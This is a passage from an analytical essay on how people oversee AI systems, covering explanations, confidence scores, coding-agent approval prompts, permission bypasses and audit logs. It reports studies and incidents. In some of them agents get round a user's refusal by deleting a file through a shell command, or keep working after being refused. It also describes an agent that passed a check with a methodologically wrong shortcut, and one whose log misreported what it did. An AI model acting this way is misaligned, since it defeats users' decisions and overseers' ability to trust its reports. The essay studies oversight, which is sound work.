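| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. This is compatible with the theory, because everyone could open the evidence and so already had an easy way to verify the verdicts. The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. The explanation of the certainty seems to offer little help with verification, yet it reduced how often people opened the evidence by as much as the explanation of the verdict did. People apparently took any substantial text about the evidence as a partial substitute for the evidence.

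The substitution did no measurable harm, perhaps because both explanations quoted the evidence and all but three of the 208 people opened at least some of it. That is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw with links to outside pages. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence in the same window, one click away, explains much of the difference. Checking was also the participants' assigned task, which tends to raise use rates.

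When asked what they had based each decision on, participants could give several answers. They named the evidence 68% of the time, the explanation 52%, the verdict 41% and the certainty score 31%. Participants who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence. Both correlations were small, but they suggest that the people most vulnerable to a persuasive wrong explanation are also the least likely to check the evidence behind it.

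The theory does better on a task where the information shown cannot settle the answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had online participants predict whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, credits and family background, made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and chose again. Some also saw which facts had weighed most in the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. Participants could confirm that a student had failed several courses, but not that the student would drop out.

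An explanation of this kind should persuade people without helping them tell good suggestions from bad, and for some participants it did. Among those who had no experience with AI, saw the text and disagreed with the system at first, 76.7% switched to its answer when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with experience were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. They must have used something other than verification, perhaps a sense of which suggestions looked odd, so Fok and Weld's "only" may be too strong. Spillner and colleagues ran this analysis after their original plan had failed, and the subgroups were small.

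Across all 283 participants analyzed, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI system alone scored 73%, about the same as participants achieved with its suggestion, the final say and, in most cases, an explanation.

### Attention to explanations depends on surprise

Spillner and colleagues planned to compare styles of explanation but dropped the plan when they saw how little time people spent reading. They had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The researchers later conceded that they had hidden it too well. It was also in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer that the system then suggested.

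Participants took 54% as long to make their final decision when the system agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Overall, they spent less than five seconds on the final decision in 44.8% of cases, though this figure seems to include a group who had no explanation to read.

Reading explanations only when surprised is a reasonable way to save effort, and it didn't obviously reduce accuracy. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, though the slow decisions were probably harder. If an explanation can't help someone verify a prediction, leaving it unread is often warranted.

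However, this habit gives people little protection against errors they share with the system. When there are only two possible answers and both the person and the system are wrong, they agree, so the person barely looks at the explanation. Participants in this experiment were wrong about 35% of the time on their own. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, about a third of its errors would have matched what they already believed. The true share is probably higher, because an unusual student record is likely to mislead both the participant and the system. People in Kelley and colleagues' survey who check when a result looks suspicious are also unlikely to catch errors that match their own beliefs.

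Those participants were ordinary users with nothing at stake. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied people much closer to professional reviewers. Its 16 participants worked at a hospital, 12 of them as ward managers or assistant managers who regularly draw up shift plans. Wearing eye-tracking glasses, they accepted or declined each suggested change to a plan, such as giving a nurse the day off on a shift with too many staff. They did this once with bare suggestions and once with a short reason under each, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

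| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of gaze on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The reasons drew attention away from the plan, where a planner would see that a change leaves a shift short of experienced staff or breaks a promise to a colleague. They did not detectably change how many suggestions people accepted. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan visually. But a reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" is a claim about the plan, and a planner can test it only by looking at the plan. It is equally possible that the reasons led people to look at the plan less even though they still needed to check it.

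The study doesn't show which of these readings is correct, because it did not score the suggestions as right or wrong. The planners still spent most of their time on the plan in both conditions, and the change in the absolute time they spent on it was not reliable. With only 16 people, similar acceptance figures can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### What a calibrated score is good for

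A confidence score could show people where to spend their effort, which a link or a trace can't do. For this, the score should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers a system rates at 80% are right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives the student 100 answers over a term. It rates 60 of them at 95%, and 57 of those are right. It rates the other 40 at 60%, and 24 of those are right. Both ratings are perfectly calibrated. The chatbot has made 19 errors, and 16 of them are among the 40 answers with the lower score. If she checks only those 40 and finds every error in them, she catches 84% of all the errors. If she ignores the scores and checks 40 answers at random, she can expect to catch seven or eight errors. If she doesn't check any answers, she won't catch any errors, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

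Calibration alone isn't enough, even for an attentive user. A chatbot that rated all 100 of these answers at 81% would also be perfectly calibrated, since 81 of them are right, but its scores would not help the student choose which ones to check. A useful score must also separate safer answers from riskier ones. Even a score that does this well gives her a reason to skip the 60 answers rated at 95%, three of which are wrong. That many errors is tolerable when the questions are about leaves, but would not be if they were about drug doses.

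People also have to understand the confidence score. The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study used charts that forecast care demand and staff absences, with a shaded band around the line that grew wider as the forecast became less certain. An information button explained the band. The researchers asked participants to pick out particular days and graded their answers with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect selection and falls when people pick wrong days or miss right ones. With the band on screen, participants averaged 0.94 when picking the days on which the plan needed changing, but only 0.38 when picking the days on which the demand forecast was least uncertain.

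The band did lower people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.00 out of 7 without it and 3.94 with it. Lower confidence can be useful when a forecast is uncertain, but people who can't tell which days are uncertain don't know when to be more cautious, so they are left with a general unease. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether these people would have made better plans with calibrated ones.

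### Whether displayed confidence changes reliance

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with a plain confidence score. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, each first alone, then with an AI system's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six aids. The 18 people whose aid showed the system's confidence next to their own became more engaged, by the researchers' measure, and more accurate. Their trust in the system didn't change significantly.

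It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the score, because Chen and colleagues compared engagement with what people did without AI help. The gain may come partly from the suggestion itself or from a third look at the question. Wrong suggestions also remained a serious problem for the aids as a whole. When the system was wrong, participants who had begun with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases.

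Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment tested the effect of the score more directly, by varying the displayed certainty and recording whether people used the verdict. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below it, so they at least behaved as though the score mattered.

In this experiment, though, the score was useless as a guide. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half the high-certainty verdicts and half the low-certainty verdicts were wrong. Choosing verdicts by their score would have worked no better than tossing a coin. Participants couldn't have known this, and it is sensible to follow a score that is supposed to track accuracy until there is reason to doubt it. The result means that a badly calibrated score can influence people as much as a good one might.

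Part of the 16-point gap may come from the claims themselves rather than the score. Everyone saw a given claim with the same certainty score, and there were only four claims at each level. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists one about American support for background checks on gun buyers among the high-certainty claims, and one about which football captains wore rainbow armbands at Euro 2020 among the low-certainty claims. People may have found some of these verdicts easier to believe than others. To isolate the effect of the score, a study would need to show the same claim at high certainty to some people and at low certainty to others.

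The number on the screen was also not what it appeared to be. The instructions told participants that it expressed how confident the system was that its verdict was correct. Warren and colleagues had derived it from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts:

entropy = −Σ P(verdict) × log P(verdict)

Suppose that a model assigns a 60% probability to "false", 30% to "true" and 10% to "not enough information". On an entropy-based certainty scale, where an even spread scores 0% and putting all the probability on one verdict scores 100%, this model scores only 18%. A verdict can therefore have a low certainty score and still be more likely right than wrong. On the windmill claim, a participant who read "31%" as the chance that the system's verdict was correct would have concluded that it was probably wrong, but the verdict was correct.

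## Approval prompts

People can ignore a citation, a reasoning display or a confidence score and still get their answer. An approval prompt is harder to ignore because the AI agent can't continue until they respond. Effective oversight depends on how carefully people judge the agent's requests and how often it has to make them.

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The developers who answer the prompts are users, though many also review code professionally. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

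Phones and web browsers asked for permission long before agents did, and people often agreed without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies that found people paid limited attention to Android's permission requests and had a limited understanding of them. Other studies found that people became habituated to repeated security warnings. Most people ignored early browser warnings about websites' security certificates, but Wang and colleagues say that simpler language, fewer warnings and safe defaults led to later improvements. A coding agent's request is harder to judge than a phone's. A phone app asks for something fixed, such as the camera, while an agent composes a new command for the task, so the developer has to work out what the command would do and whether the task calls for it.

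### From request to answer

Suppose a developer tells an agent to repair a failing test. The language model inside the agent can't touch any files itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness checks the call against its rules, then allows it, blocks it, or pauses and shows the developer a prompt. If the developer approves, the harness carries out the call and passes the output back to the model, which issues its next call. If the developer refuses, the model usually looks for another way to do the job. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session.

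Coding agents differ in when they ask for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode reads files without asking but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. By default, it asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary and would have needed an answer. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three asked before writing to a file in the project.

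People can't always predict from a setting's name when they will see a prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. When they set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to ensure they saw every request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings. Michael and Roesner conclude that people using commercial agents must often choose between frequent prompts and automated approval that they can neither see into nor control.

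Most Claude Code sessions no longer start with manual approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer reviews actions instead of the user, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since extended this to every plan. Most of the figures below come from the months before the change.

### What the prompt shows

A prompt can show anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full preview of the result. Wang and colleagues sorted products by how much they show, and found that the fullest displays go with the rarer kinds of request. A developer approving an edit to a file may see a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, and one approving a plan sees a summary of the intended steps. Most requests, however, concern a single command, and for these the prompt typically shows one line with the raw text of the command. The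 commonest prompts therefore carry the least information. (A few products show even less. Wang and colleagues put the agent Manus and ChatGPT's Actions feature in the group that gives no context.)

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows how little the text of a command can reveal. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. Only the replacement changed anything. The user could also choose to stop being asked about commands that begin with "sed -i", which edit files in place. A developer in a hurry could easily have granted standing permission to edit files just to change one word.

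Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code setup.py contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that runs a standard build command on a project with a malicious component. The prompt shows the build command but doesn't indicate that the component will copy the key the developer uses to log in to other machines. A developer could read that prompt with full attention and find no reason to refuse. Urging developers to read more carefully would not help, because the check is unintelligible rather than neglected.

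### Ways round being asked

Developers can avoid prompts in three main ways. The simplest is to choose "don't ask again" at a prompt. In Claude Code, this choice applies to file edits until the session ends and to a shell command permanently within that project. Anthropic leaves the option out when the prompt can't display everything the option would allow. The second way is an allow rule, a line in a settings file that approves in advance every command matching a pattern. The third is to bypass permission prompts, which users of several products call "YOLO mode". In Claude Code, an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions" turns this mode on. Claude Code still stops for a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, and Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host computer.

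An allow rule can be much broader than it looks. A rule that lets an agent run the project's tests is fairly narrow, but one that allows every command beginning with "python" is broad, because Python can run any program, including one that deletes or uploads files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar interpreters, which are about as permissive. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run practically any command. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all active users gave the agent that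 much freedom.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed all commands beginning with "python". Trębacz and colleagues mention one settings file that always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex in YOLO mode.

Many users also bypass approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Even a developer who caught every dangerous command in the other 75% of sessions would catch almost none in these. Some of the bypassing is probably sensible, since an agent can do much less damage in a sealed container, but the 25% figure doesn't separate those sessions from unprotected ones on a developer's laptop.

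Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most products let people widen an agent's permissions during a session, but only two let people narrow them again. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it. A temporary exception can then remain in place after it is no longer needed. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user had switched off deletion protection in the coding agent Cursor so that it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

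### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. But users rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code can present before it starts.

That may be true, but a high approval rate can't establish it. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99%. Someone who approves every request without reading it has a rate only one percentage point higher, despite catching none of the dangerous ones.

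Refusals of harmless requests blur the picture further. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate for those requests, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a 97% approval rate could come from a developer who rejects every dangerous request and also about 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. The same rate could equally come from a developer who approves every dangerous request and rejects about 3% of the harmless ones.

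A reviewer can approve nearly all actions and still catch most of those it should refuse. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions that reach it, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. In tests on artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, the reviewer refused 90% of the actions.

The figure for plans is more informative, since people who reject two plans in five are evidently reading at least some of them. But it doesn't measure how often they catch problems either, because rejecting a plan is often a way of editing it. Claude Code's "No, keep planning" option lets the user say what to change, and a developer may send back a safe plan because it puts a function in the wrong file. Plans also describe the work in ordinary language before it has begun, when the developer is still thinking about what they want.

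The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that people became less careful. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but agents may have made fewer objectionable requests. The people answering may also have changed, because an automated reviewer became available in the meantime and those who most disliked prompts could switch to it.

### Planting a dangerous command

Measuring what people catch requires showing them requests they should refuse. Anthropic did this in a seeded-error experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what was described as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded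 whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

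| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught little that the automated reviewer missed. They stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, so combining their refusals with its own would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

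The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation or tiredness could explain the testers' decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the testers who got through more than 50 prompts had been clicking fastest all along, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than an effect of the prompts.

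With so many testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a more serious concern, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped out the test environment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers may have reasoned that a dangerous command couldn't hurt anybody there, which comes close to warranted non-use. Developers who could lose a week of unsaved work would probably check more carefully.

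Other features of the design should have made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were under evaluation, which tends to make people more careful. The planted command was blatant, and because it replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, it presumably had little to do with the work in progress. In real sessions, dangerous requests often grow out of the task, which makes them harder to recognise than an unrelated command. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

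Anthropic also published no figure for how many harmless requests either side refused during the study. Its earlier tests suggest that the automated reviewer rarely blocks harmless actions, though it missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, which it sells, and the dangerous commands were part of a study it had commissioned. An academic experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. In that experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

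The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch on their own projects, and the true figure could well be higher. But it would have to be much higher to make the prompts dependable. If developers working on their own code caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did on someone else's, they would still approve nearly half of them.

### Damage on real computers

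Data from real projects avoids the artificial setting, but researchers can't control which users are compared. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

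This difference is weaker evidence than the experiment. Developers chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged minor matters more readily in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of flagged auto-mode sessions even if it were equally common in both modes.

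Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the pages where developers report software faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads that character as shorthand for the directory. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

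The researchers traced each report to failures of the model, the harness or the user's review, and a single report could involve all three. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and user review to 105. In 80 of those 105, or about three quarters, the user had set up automatic approval, so the agent acted without asking. In 31, the prompts didn't tell the user enough. Six reports involved both problems.

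That proportion probably understates how often developers approve prompts carelessly. The researchers' two labels don't clearly cover a developer who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading, and developers may be reluctant to admit this in public. The collection, like the database of invented court citations, leaves out the errors that people caught, so it can't show how often review works or fails.

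### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only for particular details, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

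One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another objected that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to speed up work.

About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request would write or delete something or give the agent higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Checking selectively is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the testers who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

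The two results could both be accurate. The survey's volunteers came from professional contacts and online forums, and people who choose to answer questions about permissions probably care more about them than most. They were also describing their own work rather than a stranger's test environment. A deeper problem with the strategy is that developers must notice a request is a deletion before they can give it extra scrutiny, and someone who is skimming may not. Even reading the whole prompt won't reveal a deletion inside a script with an innocent name. So people can sincerely report that they slow down for dangerous requests while approving the ones they never recognised as dangerous.

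Even a user who notices the danger and refuses may not stop the agent. One of the interviewees refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Zhong and colleagues found reports in which an agent, blocked from deleting a file with its built-in tool, deleted it with a shell command instead. A refusal applies only to the command on the screen, and an agent still pursuing the same goal can often reach the same result with another command.

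## Audit logs and records of agent actions

An audit log is a stored record of what a system did. It should include cases where a developer refuses a command and the agent gets the same result another way. Unlike an approval prompt, a log doesn't interrupt anyone, and the agent carries on whether or not a person reads it, so problems may go unnoticed even when the log is complete.

### What a log contains

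Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test and comes back an hour later to find that it passes. The log would typically contain her request, the agent's plan, the commands it ran and their output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors as the usual contents. If the agent made the test pass by deleting the part that failed, the deletion should appear somewhere in the log.

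Finding the relevant evidence in an agent's logs can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. To work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them to check the answer would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. The evidence may also be scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory, and a user who reads all of it may still not learn why the agent preferred one source to another.

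Some log entries are more reliable than others. An entry is unlikely to be wrong when the harness records a command as it runs it, but a model's description of what it did is only a claim. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error.

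Logs also leave out much of what people did, such as whether they checked an action carefully before approving it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which system-level logs don't capture.

### Three uses of a log

In 2018, dozens of employees at the Haga hospital in The Hague looked at the medical file of a reality-television star who was a patient there. The hospital later gave official warnings to 85 people who had no part in treating her (DutchNews.nl, 2019). When people investigate a known failure like this one, they usually know roughly where in the log to look.

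A log can also deter misuse. A nurse who knows that opening a file records her name may decide not to open it, even if nobody would have checked. But this works only while staff believe that somebody sometimes reads the log. Logging didn't deter those 85 people, though nobody can count the curious colleagues who held back. With an AI agent, a log is most likely to deter the people who set the agent's permissions and approve its actions.

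Routine review is the only use of logs that requires reading them when nothing seems wrong, and the only one that sets out to find failures nobody suspects. An investigation may establish exactly how an agent deleted a customer database, but it won't restore the data. So when a company offers its logs as a reason to trust an agent, it matters which use the company has in mind.

### What the AI Act requires

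The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events relevant to monitoring by the provider (its supplier) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

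Article 19 then requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Paragraph 6 of Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows. None of these provisions requires anyone to read the logs, so a company could meet the retention duty by storing every entry for six months and then deleting them all unread.

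It might still break the Act, because other provisions require monitoring. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation based on the provider's instructions, and to suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 72 places a stronger duty on providers, whose monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the product's life.

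However, neither provision specifies how often anyone must check, or requires a person to read the logs at all. A provider could comply by analysing error rates and customer complaints, and a deployer could comply by watching a dashboard if the instructions require no more. How much log reading Article 26 requires will therefore depend heavily on providers' instructions, and a provider that wants its product to seem easy to run has a reason to ask for little.

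These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also requires the Commission to issue guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which could be more specific about logs. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that many mid-sized companies would struggle to read their logs if they wanted to. It argues that they usually have a policy on keeping records but often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve them.

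### How often hospitals read their logs

Hospitals have long logged who opens a patient's record, and Dutch investigations of two hospitals produced a rare count of how often anyone checked those logs. The Amsterdam hospital OLVG treats about 500,000 patients a year and had 5,890 employees in 2018, according to a decision by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021). The hospital's software automatically logged who opened which file. Privacy Matters' *The Netherlands* reports that the hospital made two random checks and eight incidental ones between 1 January 2018 and 17 April 2019. Each check apparently covered one patient's record.

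Ten records in fifteen and a half months is about one for every 50,000 patients the hospital treats in a year. Only the two random checks were clearly routine review. The regulator fined OLVG €440,000, partly for this limited review and partly for weak login security. Its announcement, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021), says that during the investigation the hospital introduced a structural procedure for reviewing its logs.

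The Haga hospital did no better. In 2018 it examined its logs only when a patient or employee asked, apart from one proactive check, according to Osborne Clarke's *IT and data*. The regulator originally fined it €460,000, though Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* lists the fine at €350,000. The hospital cited the work involved and suggested that it could check only a limited sample of files. SmartHealth (2019) reports that Haga had 28,500 admissions, 158,000 first outpatient visits and 52,000 emergency consultations in 2017. So many patients generate more entries than anyone could read, which justifies sampling the records or having software search them, but not making only one proactive check in a year.

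Both hospitals came under investigation because staff had been prying into files, so their review rates may be lower than average. European data protection law requires only security "appropriate to the risk", but in these cases the Dutch regulator concluded that, for medical files, this includes reviewing the logs regularly and systematically. The authorities that enforce the AI Act could interpret its duty to monitor in the same way.

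*Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), a broader survey by the US health department's inspectorate (HHS OIG), gives a less bleak picture. The inspectorate sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received payments for using electronic records, and 95% replied. Nearly all had the recommended audit functions. According to *OIG report says EHRs ripe for fraud*, most said they analysed the logs, but only to protect patients' privacy, not to detect fraud. Hospitals blamed a lack of staff, poor training, missing user guides and an inability to interpret the data. In an interview published by HHS OIG, one of its staff said that nearly half of the hospitals could delete their logs and a third could switch them off.

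These are self-reports, and a hospital that says it analyses its logs may examine ten records a year or ten thousand. The gap between privacy and fraud also matters, because privacy reviews look at who opened a file, while fraud reviews look at who changed it and how. A hospital can therefore review its logs regularly without using them for one of their main purposes.

Even people whose job was to find improper payments mostly didn't use the logs. InformationWeek's *Feds Must Prioritize EHR Billing Fraud, Watchdogs Say* reports that the inspectorate surveyed 18 contractors that process or investigate claims for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and found that three used audit log data. The inspectorate recommended that Medicare's administrators direct contractors to use the logs, but the administrators only partly agreed.

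Each entry in a hospital's access log contains only a name, a file and a time. An agent's log is longer and much harder to interpret, so the obstacles that hospitals reported are likely to be at least as serious for people who oversee agents.

### A right answer from one fly

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary scientific work properly. The researchers set a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, and then examine its output, traces and logs.

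In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the researchers' margin for a correct answer, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it.

The researchers reviewed the steps and found that the agent had used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

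In an invented example, the group averages 12 millimetres a second with the light on, the chosen fly averages 12.2, and the researchers accept any answer within 0.5 of the chosen fly's average. An agent that reports the group average passes. In the next video the chosen fly averages only 7, and the same shortcut gives a badly wrong answer. A test of only the first output would not have caught the problem.

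To catch the shortcut, the laboratory needed a log detailed enough to show the missing step, time to reconstruct what the agent had done, and someone who knew that the averaging should start with individual flies. A reader without that knowledge could have read the same log, seen that the calculation ran without errors, and approved it. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to explain its actions instead, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

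The lead researcher described another fault. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so if an agent moves data between the two without adjusting, every label can shift by one video frame. The fault is easy to miss because the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

The fly case shows that a log can reveal what the output doesn't show, but not how often reviewers would find it. The reviewers here were specialists whose project was to find faults in agents, and they had set the task and knew the right answer. Most people give work to an agent because they don't have the answer yet.

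### Judging an agent by its trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well people do in a position closer to an ordinary user's. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

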